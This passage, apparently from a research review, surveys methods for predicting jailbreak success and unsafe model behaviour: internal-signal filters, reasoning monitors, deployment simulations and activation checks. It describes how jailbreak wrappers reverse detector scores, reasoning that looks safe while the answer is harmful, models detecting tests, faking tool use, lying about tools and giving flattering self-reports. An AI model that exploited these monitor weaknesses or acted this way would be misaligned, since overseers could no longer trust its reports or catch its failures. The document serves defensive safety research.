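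The reversal also appeared with other scores and a second judge. Four other internal signals separated harmful from benign wrapped requests with AUROCs of 0.751 to 0.828, but their AUROCs for predicting actual success were only 0.145 to 0.248. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, there were 14 successes instead of 27, and the main score's AUROC was still 0.220. Some of the effect came from differences between the kinds of wrapper, but after Luo and colleagues removed those differences, the AUROC was 0.333, still clearly below 0.5.

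Results for other target models were more mixed. The Llama-based score had an AUROC of 0.163 for attacks on a Qwen model, though only ten of those attacks succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.491 for attacks on a Mistral model, which complied with about 70% of harmful requests with or without a wrapper. Recomputing the score inside each target model did not make it a useful predictor of success. Luo and colleagues also tried seven stronger automated attacks on Llama, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 with Llama Guard as the judge.

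A plausible explanation is that the score and the refusal depend on some of the same internal features, so a wrapper that weakens those features lowers the score and makes the model more likely to comply. Luo and colleagues have a slightly different hypothesis, that wrapping weakens the features behind the score and separately changes the processes that control compliance. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 study, supports the idea that two processes are involved. It found separate directions in a model's activations for harmfulness and refusal. Pushing the activations along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without reversing its internal judgement of whether the request was harmful.

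A detector outside the target model doesn't necessarily have this problem. Llama Guard, applied to the wrapped prompts, predicted success with an AUROC of 0.507, which is about chance rather than reversed. On 350 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a collection based on real users' tactics, its AUROC was 0.625, compared with 0.359 for the main score.

### What a filter would stop

Luo and colleagues set the filter's threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, and it flagged 5.7% of new ones. Among the wrapped attacks on Llama, it stopped 31 of the 73 that would have failed anyway (42.5%) and 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded (14.8%). With the threshold set to flag 10% of benign prompts, it stopped 80.8% of the attacks that would have failed and 29.6% of those that would have succeeded.

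The filter still reduced the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23. This made it about 2.6 times as effective as blocking requests at random with the same false-alarm rate, which would have stopped only one or two. The reversed ranking explains only about a quarter of the successful attacks that the filter missed. Luo and colleagues estimate that the filter would have missed about half of them even without a wrapper, because it was not sensitive enough.

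However, passing the filter is no evidence that a harmful request is safe to answer. Among the wrapped harmful requests that passed, 35% received a harmful answer, compared with 27% before filtering.

### What outcome labels add

Luo and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the same attention measurements, using labels for whether each attack had succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.930 on wrapped harmful requests with goals absent from its training data. The AUROC fell to 0.875 when they also left one kind of wrapper out of training and tested on it.

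The measurements therefore contained most of the information needed to predict success. The original 2,000 labels did not help to find it because they did not record outcomes. At most 200 outcome labels were enough. If the new classifier had blocked as many of the wrapped harmful requests as the original filter did, only 6.2% of those that passed would have received a harmful answer.

This matters for zero-shot methods because researchers usually test them on prompt labels, as they did with GradSafe. A high score on such a test is evidence that the method recognises harmful requests, but it cannot show how much less accurately the method predicts failures than a supervised classifier does.

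Outcome labels can also become wrong when the model, sampling method or judge changes. With the second judge's labels, the new classifier's AUROC was 0.883. A version trained and tested on the WildJailbreak prompts reached 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a simple word-frequency classifier. The five wrappers were also similar fixed texts, which probably made the unseen one easier to classify. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on outcome labels for a wider range of attacks. Their accuracy exceeded 80% on familiar attack types for three of five models but was often worse than guessing on unfamiliar types.

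### Asking the model whether it will refuse

One zero-shot method is to ask the target model what it will do. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave each model the same request in a new conversation and recorded its answer. The test used 300 plain requests at five levels of harm, each with two paraphrases.

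Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. Accuracy was much lower on requests that a model refused only some of the time. Among these, accuracy ranged from 55.6% to 77.8% on the requests that the model usually answered.

High overall accuracy may not require much self-knowledge. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of "borderline" requests and 57% of "likely harmful" ones. If the models also answered every safer request and refused every clearly harmful one, a rule that predicted refusal for the two most harmful levels would be right about 93% of the time. For plain requests like these, recognising harm is almost enough to predict refusal. Responses to wrapped requests are harder to predict because the model may comply despite the harm.

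Claude Sonnet 4 made 63 wrong predictions, and in 60 of them it predicted that it would refuse but then complied. A monitor that relied on these predictions would not have flagged those 60 cases, although complying with a borderline request is not always a failure.

Self-prediction is weaker for other kinds of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own results on nine behavioural tests. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models were shown the test items. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead worked just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The predictions seem to reflect a rough picture of how AI systems behave, with little information specific to each model.

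### How much does it help to wait?

A model that samples its answers may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so a predictor that uses only the prompt can at best estimate the probability of compliance. If that probability were 27% for every harmful request, no such predictor could do better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) at predicting which ones the model would comply with.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) includes a test on prompts that had led to both safe and harmful answers, so the prompt alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers found 82 such prompts after collecting 1,250 answers from a small reasoning model. Monitors that received only the prompt performed near chance. Probes on the activations of a second model that had processed the first model's reasoning achieved an AUROC of up to 0.696.

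The first few words of an answer provide some of the missing information, and using them requires no outcome labels. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, used fixed lists of words typical of compliance, such as "Sure", and of refusal, such as "Sorry". At each step, they took the ten highest logits from each list and computed

margin = mean logit of compliance words − mean logit of refusal words

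Across 720 attempts to jailbreak four open models with three types of attack, the margin predicted success with an AUROC of 0.680 before the first token and 0.771 when averaged over the first five. Searching for refusal keywords gave 0.748, and a classifier trained on outcome labels and 13 features of the margin gave 0.826. On this pooled data, averaging over five tokens closed more than half the gap in AUROC between the initial margin and the trained classifier.

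A developer who monitors one model under one type of attack may not see that gain. Within the 12 combinations of model and attack, the average AUROC rose only from 0.705 to 0.717. Most of the pooled gain therefore seems to come from differences between models and attacks.

Park and colleagues also stopped answers in which refusal words had not overtaken compliance words within five tokens. This rule reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1% without stopping any plain harmless requests. But it stopped 46% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, so it was partly detecting the wrapper. Also checking the margin before the first token lowered that 46% to 12.6%.

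*SafeSwitch* (2025) trains one supervised probe to recognise unsafe requests and another to predict whether the model will comply, then combines them. The combination outperformed a single probe for unsafe behaviour by at least 4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 exceeded 0.90 once the model had written three tokens.

### Judging a partial answer

Mishra and colleagues measured how much of an answer a classifier needs to see to tell whether it is harmful. They tested five existing classifiers before and after fine-tuning them on the study's own data, which included about 1,100 harmful answers. They call the classifiers "zero-shot" before fine-tuning, but all five had already been trained on labelled data from elsewhere. The comparison therefore shows how much labels for the right target help, and doesn't include a zero-shot predictor in this report's sense. The table gives F1 for finding harmful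 answers.

| Classifier | Off the shelf: prompt only | Off the shelf: prompt and answer | Fine-tuned: prompt only | Fine-tuned: prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| WildGuard | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| LAYA | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

Given the full answer, the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.11 to 0.60 off the shelf and 0.65 to 0.81 after fine-tuning. WildGuard improved least, probably because it was already trained to classify answers as harmful or harmless. DeBERTa-v3 was built to detect prompt injections, so including the answer did not help until fine-tuning changed what it detects.

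The prompt-only results may be too low, because Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers on prompts with answers and then tested them without the answers. They did not train a classifier on prompts alone. The mismatch between training and testing probably hurt Llama Guard most.

With only the first 30% of an answer's tokens, the fine-tuned classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had with the whole answer. Llama Guard's AUPRC was about 0.05 with the prompt alone, 0.78 with 30% of the answer and 0.885 with all of it.

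An early decision is less impressive if harmful answers are harmful from the start. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that this is true of nearly every harmful answer in typical datasets, so a classifier can score well from the prompt alone. Llama Guard was evidently not doing this, since its AUPRC with only the prompt was close to chance. The other four relied more on the prompt. These results don't show how well the classifiers would handle an answer that starts out harmless and becomes dangerous later.

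If a developer labels the opening words of every harmful answer as harmful, a classifier may learn to treat ordinary words such as "The" as signs of harm. *Predict, Don't React* avoids this by labelling each partial answer with the average harmfulness of its likely continuations. If three of ten sampled continuations were fully harmful and the rest safe, the label would be 0.3.

A live monitor can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen too much of it. Mishra and colleagues did not run their classifiers live, so they have no figures for either error.

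### Predicting an answer from unfinished reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor more time. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether a monitor can use this reasoning to predict if the final answer will be safe. They used open models that had learned to reason from maths and science examples. These models had no further safety training and often complied with harmful requests.

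The researchers cut each chain of thought after every sentence and had the model answer from that point. An automated judge from the relevant benchmark labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The monitors received the harmful request and the reasoning up to the cut, but not the answer.

The text-based monitors included GPT-4.1-nano with only an instruction; the benchmark's own harmfulness classifier, applied to the reasoning; and ModernBERT, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned on labelled examples. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the reasoning. The table shows F1 out of 100 for one seven-billion-parameter model. F1 here measures how well each monitor finds the *safe* answers, which were the minority.

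| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Benchmark's harmfulness classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| ModernBERT, trained on outcome labels | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Linear probe, trained on outcome labels | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe outperformed the prompted model by 17 to 20 points. Outcome labels alone do not explain this, because ModernBERT had them too and did worse than the prompted model on two of the three benchmarks. The probe also had activations, but Chan and colleagues did not test a label-free method that uses them, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of activations from that of labels.

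In a smaller test with 60 cases, a probe trained on 100 examples beat GPT-4.1, even when GPT-4.1's prompt included the same examples. It also beat seven computer science graduate students. Students who had studied the examples scored 52 and the others scored 57, a difference well within the variation between students. One student estimated that studying the 100 examples properly would take 20 hours.

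The probe's advantage was smaller on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It still had the best F1, but a harmfulness classifier applied to each paragraph of the reasoning had an AUPRC 0.5 points higher on one model and 6.9 points higher on the other. GPT-4.1-nano is far weaker than current models, so these results are weak evidence of how well a frontier model would do as a zero-shot monitor.

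A model's written reasoning can mislead any monitor that reads it. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then answered anyway. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that the reasoning appeared safe but the answer was harmful in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Predictions improved more gradually with additional reasoning than they did with partial answers. The probe's F1 was about 50 before any reasoning and rose roughly linearly to between 75 and 80 by the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction requires about half the reasoning. Probes trained on complete reasoning predicted later outcomes better than probes trained specifically to do so, which suggests that whether the model will comply is often determined early.

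Developers can also train the target model to be easier to predict. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) repeated this kind of test on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model after further training meant to make its reasoning more informative. Predictions of whether its answers would be safe improved on all three benchmarks, both for monitors that read the text and for a probe on the model's activations.

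## Can unsafe behaviour be forecast before a model is trained or released?

A company deciding whether to train or release a model needs to know how often the model will fail overall, rather than whether it will comply with a single request.

A forecast of this overall rate is useful only if it is more accurate than assuming *no change*, which means that the new model will fail as often as the one it replaces. Assuming no change takes no extra work if the company already measures the old model, and it is often close because an update may leave many behaviours nearly as common as before. If the true rate moves by only one percentage point, a forecast that is wrong by three points is worse than assuming no change.

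### Forecasting from the training data

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can make a model less safe. In a test reported in *From Data to Behavior*, the open model Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of attack prompts before fine-tuning and 44.85% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary requests and answers, none of them about safety. The paper's method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), tries to forecast the new rate from the training data, without doing the fine-tuning or using labelled failures.

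The original model first processes each of the *n* training examples, and MDF records the activations h at the last token, at every layer *l*. It then averages them:

m_l = (1/n) Σ h_i,l, summed over the examples *i*

Next, the original model answers the test prompts while MDF adds this average to the model's own activations *a* at each layer:

a′_l = a_l + α · m_l

α sets how strongly the average is added. A safety classifier labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the forecast is the share labelled unsafe. The idea is that the average contains faint traces of what the model would learn from the data, and that adding it makes those traces strong enough to affect the answers. In the researchers' timing tests, MDF took 10% to 27% as long as fine-tuning.

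They tested it on four datasets. The table shows unsafe rates in percent and errors in percentage points.

| Training data | Actual rate after fine-tuning | MDF forecast | MDF error | Error of "no change" (40.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, some safety topics | 41.85 | 47.25 | 5.40 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary requests, no safety topics | 44.85 | 52.10 | 7.25 | 4.10 |
| Secure code | 47.85 | 45.05 | 2.80 | 7.10 |
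| Insecure code | 45.40 | 44.85 | 0.55 | 4.65 |

The figures are comparable because they all come from the same 200 attack prompts, with ten answers to each, and setting α to 0 gives exactly 40.75%. Predicting no change would have been closer for both sets of ordinary requests, while MDF was closer for both sets of code. The two were nearly tied on average across the four sets, with MDF off by 4.0 points and the no-change prediction off by 4.2.

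Each time, MDF correctly forecast that the rate would rise, but a rule that always forecast an increase would also have been right. MDF also forecast that both sets of ordinary requests would do more damage than either set of code, but the opposite happened.

The paper compares MDF with a random baseline, which adds random features to the activations instead of the data's average. This lowered the unsafe rate to 35.68%, so not every disturbance of the activations raises it. The comparison does not test whether MDF predicts better than assuming that nothing will change. That assumption was more accurate than the random baseline on all four datasets, because the baseline moved the rate in the wrong direction.

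The forecast also depends heavily on α. The researchers used the largest value at which the model still wrote coherently, which was 2 for the ordinary requests. With an α of 1, the two forecasts would have been 43.25% and 46.90%, with errors of 1.40 and 2.05 points, but knowing that 1 was the better choice would have required fine-tuning a model first. For the data with safety topics, both adding and subtracting the average raised the unsafe rate, which reached 48.00% at an α of −2. Some of the increase that MDF forecast for this dataset may therefore come from disturbing the model, rather than from what the model would learn from the data.

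The evidence for using MDF to detect hidden influences in training data is stronger. In another experiment, a model instructed to love Ronald Reagan generated the training data, and the researchers removed anything that looked related to Reagan. GPT-4o found no sign of bias in the remaining data, even with a prompt that explained how such influences work. Fine-tuning on this data raised the share of answers that named Reagan as a favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. MDF correctly forecast a rise, but only to 22.0%. Its forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change for three of the four preferences tested this way. The exception was New York City, where the share fell from 75.8% to 3.4% but MDF forecast a rise to 83.0%.

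### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation forecasts misbehaviour more directly. Williams and colleagues had each new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model's deployment. GPT-5, prompted to look for one kind of misbehaviour at a time, judged the replies, and the researchers counted the misbehaviour it found. These prompted judges replace labelled failures, although OpenAI had validated them for earlier safety reports.

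The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. The judges looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included lying about tools and claiming to have finished an unfinished task.

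The same judges measured the actual rates after each release. A consistent mistake by the judges would affect both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

The researchers revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release to make the simulation more realistic, but fixed them before looking at the outcomes. The table shows rates for six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

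| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 actual rate ("no change") | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the simulation's predictive skill, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and the old model's rates already show which ones. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from the old model's rates.

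Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change. They scored both forecasts with the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that Weng and colleagues also used for prompted judges. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was not lower, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation did better where behaviour had changed. It was closer than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. A company can't use this difference to choose between the forecasts, because it does not know beforehand which rates will change.

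The simulation can also predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common, which a forecast of no change cannot do. For changes of at least 1.5-fold, it got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that caused failures in the past, cover only nine kinds of disallowed content. On those nine, the simulation got 12 of 13 large changes right, compared with seven for the usual tests.

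The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The simulated rates still differed from the real ones, so the main problem was the simulated environment rather than changes in what users asked. This was probably because the simulation generated replies through a different system from the one serving live traffic. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

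The environment is harder to reproduce for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls to files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. A separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulating model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of other tool calls and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, and mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

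Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can make similar forecasts from public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

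### Failures too rare to sample

A simulation can miss rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

Failures that nobody has thought of are even harder to forecast, because somebody has to notice them before a judge can count them. Williams and colleagues look for them with an automated audit. The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, but this is only one example, and the behaviour is fairly common. They assume that the audit finds any new misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. Under that assumption, auditing about 700,000 conversations could rule out only new misbehaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000. A behaviour half as common would appear about ten times on average, so it could easily appear fewer than ten times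 by chance. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a billion replies would contain 30,000 failures.

One suggestion for estimating how often rare failures occur is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose a failure occurs only in one kind of conversation, which makes up 0.1% of traffic, and in one in 10,000 of those conversations. Its overall rate is 1 in 10 million. A simulation of a million conversations of that kind would produce about 100 failures, and multiplying the observed rate by 0.001 would give the overall rate. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky. It would not help with failures that depend on a new ability, such as using a tool that appears in no past conversation.

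### Comparing a new model with models already tested

A company that deploys many models, or one model with many different instructions, may not want to run thousands of attacks on each. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) estimates how vulnerable a new model is to jailbreaks from its similarity to models already tested. The study used 79 models from 24 providers and a full test of 2,622 prompts.

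Every model answers the same small set of *m* prompts. A separate program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. If M_i is the table of model *i*'s embeddings, with one row per prompt, the distance between models *i* and *j* is

D_ij = ‖M_i − M_j‖ / √m

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A standard technique then places all the models on an eight-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible. The forecast for the new model comes from the known attack success rates of models near it on the map. In one version, it is the average rate of the five nearest.

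The method uses labels from 50 already tested models in each trial instead of labelled failures from the new model. Like LEMON, it is therefore not zero-shot by the definition used here. The new model also has to answer *m* attack prompts, so one could instead count how many of those attacks succeed. Helm and colleagues tested the map, the direct count and a weighted combination of the two. The table shows the change in average error relative to the direct count, in percentage points of attack success.

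| Prompts sent to the new model | Map alone | Map and direct count combined |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 better | 4.9 better |
| 10 | 0.6 worse | 2.2 better |
| 50 | 4.7 worse | 0.2 better |

With 50 prompts, 98% fewer than usual, the combination finds the most vulnerable quarter of models with an AUPRC of 0.94, where guessing would score about 0.25. The other models contribute almost nothing to this headline result, and 50 direct attacks alone would do nearly as well. The map is most useful when the company can send only a few prompts.

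For a model with no predecessor, the closest equivalent to predicting no change is predicting the average rate of other models, or of other models from the same provider. The combination predicted as well as or better than the provider's average with as few as two prompts.

Harmless prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so a model's answers to ordinary questions evidently contain some information about how it responds to attacks. A company could therefore screen models without sending them harmful prompts, as long as it has enough tested models for comparison.

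### Checking the model's activations

Someone who downloads an open model may want to know whether its safety training is still there, since thousands of altered versions are in circulation. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a check that takes less than a minute and works without the model generating any text. It uses 16 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful and a harmless prompt on similar subjects. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse.

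The check finds the direction from the average activations of the harmless prompts to those of the harmful ones, and measures every prompt's position along it. The score is the separation between the two groups:

separation = (mean position of harmful prompts − mean position of harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation

A low score suggests that the model does not clearly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The prompts are labelled by whether they are harmful, not by whether the model failed on them.

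Messenger computed the score for 14 models with one to nine billion parameters. Some had normal safety training, some had never had any, and others had been altered to stop them refusing. The score correlated at −0.546 with the share of 20 harmful requests each model complied with, so a linear fit would explain about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was −0.42, which could easily be due to chance with 14 models.

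Messenger's threshold for passing is a separation of 3.5. The check flagged six of the eight models that complied with at least three quarters of the harmful requests, and none of the other six models. But Messenger set the threshold using these same models. When each model in turn was left out of setting the thresholds, the check put 10 of the 14 (71%) in the category that Messenger had assigned. In two of the four mismatches, the check's category fit the model's behaviour better than the assigned one did.

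The scores are also imprecise. Messenger estimated how much they would vary with different prompt pairs, and for 26 of 42 measurements the 95% interval included the passing threshold.

One of the two unsafe models that passed the check was a Gemma model whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. It complied with every request, but its separation was 4.54, almost the same as the original model's 4.66. Comparing its direction with the original model's revealed the change. The other was a Llama model fine-tuned to be "uncensored". It complied with 97% of requests, and neither its separation nor its direction revealed the change. It still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but answered the harmful ones anyway, as a model can when a jailbreak succeeds.

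The score is also weak evidence of how safe a normally trained model is. The six ordinary models that passed complied with between 5% and 57% of the harmful requests, and the correlation between separation and compliance among them is about 0.04. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the overall correlation seems to come mainly from the difference between models with and without working safety training.

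*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to rank models more finely by following their activations through whole conversations. Each model processes several kinds of prepared conversation, including harmless ones, jailbreaks, and the same jailbreaks with the assistant's replies replaced by refusals. N-GLARE records the activations just before each reply. It finds the directions in which activations vary during harmless conversations, then measures how sharply the activations in each conversation turn away from those directions. The score compares the distributions of these angles between the kinds of conversation. The method requires examples of jailbreaks, but no record of whether they worked.

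Lin and colleagues report that the resulting ranking of more than 40 models agrees closely with rankings from 21 conventional attack tests, at less than 1% of the cost. The data in the paper's appendix are hard to reconcile with this. The appendix lists each model's overall safety result and the two ratios that make up its score. For 33 of the models, the rank correlation between the average of the two ratios and the safety result is only about 0.2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, has one of the best safety results and one of the lowest scores.

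The ranking also depends on which jailbreak conversations the researchers use. Rankings from different collections of conversations had an average Kendall correlation of 0.54, which means that about 77% of model pairs were in the same order in any two rankings, on average.

N-GLARE may be more useful for following one model during training. In runs meant to make a model safer, one version of the score changed before the refusal rate did in 74% of cases, typically by about four training steps. It did not consistently change before the unsafe rate, moving first in 45% of cases and later in 48%.

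### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to forecast a new model's behaviour is to ask it what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour barely predicted what they did in nine behavioural tests. Most of their study is about whether a model's correct predictions reflect information specific to that model or only general information about AI systems.

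They tested nine models from six companies, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. Each test measured how a model's behaviour varied with the situation. In the sycophancy test, for example, the model answered exam questions and the user objected to its correct answers. The researchers recorded how often the model gave in for each exam subject. A model with self-knowledge should predict in which subjects it will give in most often.

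To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar kept the information the same but changed whom the question was about or who answered it. The table shows how strongly each prediction correlated with the target model's behaviour, averaged over tests and models. The first three predictions used the exact test questions.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
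| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models, each asked about itself, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Even other models' descriptions of themselves fitted the target model better than its own description did. Averaging several answers removes some noise, which could explain part of the third result. A comparison without averaging gave similar results, with a model's predictions correlating at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

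A model given its own results from other situations did not show any special insight into its own behaviour either. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 when given the same results.

These comparisons would prove little about self-knowledge if all models behaved alike, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to each model. It was only about 4% for a test of which exam subjects a model finds hard, but up to 97% for tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies. The policy tests therefore provide the strongest evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

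Asking a model about itself consistently made the answer more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger, more recent models were no better at describing themselves, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour helped it describe the behaviour in those records, but also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it behaved before fine-tuning.

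The best predictor in the table is other models' measured behaviour. Like the no-change prediction, it assumes that the new model will act like existing ones. It indicates the situations in which a model is most likely to misbehave, but the correlation does not measure whether it gets the overall rate right. It also failed on one of the policy tests, with a correlation of −0.09. Where models differ this much, a developer has little choice but to test the new model directly.

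## What must a benchmark contain to test these predictions?

A useful benchmark contains cases that a predictor can't classify correctly using features unrelated to safety, such as prompt length. If all the harmful prompts are long and all the harmless ones are short, counting words will separate them perfectly. The benchmark also needs labels for the event the predictor is supposed to predict, and enough harmless cases to show how many false alarms to expect when failures are rare.

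### Labels from a named model and judge

To test predictions of failure, a benchmark must contain a named target model's answers, with outcome labels from a named judge. The judge must be named because judges can disagree widely about the same answers.

Luo and colleagues had several judges label the results of automated attacks on Llama. For Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, Llama Guard counted 94% of the attacks as successful and Qwen3-14B counted 26%. Llama Guard had guided several of the attack searches, so some attacks may have exploited its mistakes. A third judge marked about 30% of word-for-word refusals as successes, and the researchers excluded its labels from their statistical tests.

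The wording of the judge's instructions can also change how many answers it labels harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares instructions that mean the same thing but describe the judge differently. The same model consistently labelled more answers harmful when it was described as a "seasoned content safety specialist" than as a "senior AI safety evaluator". The study has no human labels to show which version was more accurate. A benchmark should therefore name the judge model, publish its exact instructions, and keep both fixed.

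Agreement between judges also varies with the kind of failure. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a test of sycophancy, two general-purpose models agreed with each other at 0.80, but Llama Guard agreed with them at only 0.24 and 0.28. Llama Guard's developers built it to recognise harmful content, so it may be the wrong judge for sycophancy.

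A benchmark also needs enough cases of each outcome. In a jailbreak test by Li and colleagues, every answer received the same label, which left the AUROC undefined. Only two of 200 labelled answers from their sycophancy test were unsafe.

### How surface cues inflate scores

Many tests of prompt detectors combine a collection of harmful requests with an unrelated collection of ordinary ones. The two collections may differ in topic, phrasing, length, or whether the prompts end with a full stop. A classifier can learn to detect any of these differences instead of harm.

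In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated what probes learn from such data. They trained them on the last-layer activations of seven open models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. However, a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words or short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

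The researchers then changed the test data. The table shows results for probes on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data | Test data | Correct label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and BeaverTails | New prompts from both datasets | Mixed | 99.5 |
| Alpaca and BeaverTails | HarmBench | Malicious | 29.0 |
| Alpaca and BeaverTails | AdvBench | Malicious | 41.7 |
| Alpaca and BeaverTails | Dolly | Harmless | 86.0 |
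| Alpaca and AdvBench | New prompts from both datasets | Mixed | 99.5 |
| Alpaca and AdvBench | AdvBench with the harmful content replaced | Harmless | 20.6 |
| Alpaca and AdvBench | The same harmless prompts, paraphrased | Harmless | 96.0 |

For all seven models, accuracy on unfamiliar malicious datasets was 56 to 99 points lower than on familiar ones. These datasets contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy is the detection rate at the probe's original threshold. It does not measure whether the probe still ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones.

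Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in prompts with as few changes as possible, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". On the three models tested this way, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the resulting harmless prompts, evidently because they were responding to the form of the request. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

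The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that labelled anything unfamiliar as harmless would also pass the test. The probes had labelled most prompts from unfamiliar malicious datasets as harmless. Paraphrasing the malicious prompts as well would help to show whether the probes treat all unfamiliar prompts this way.

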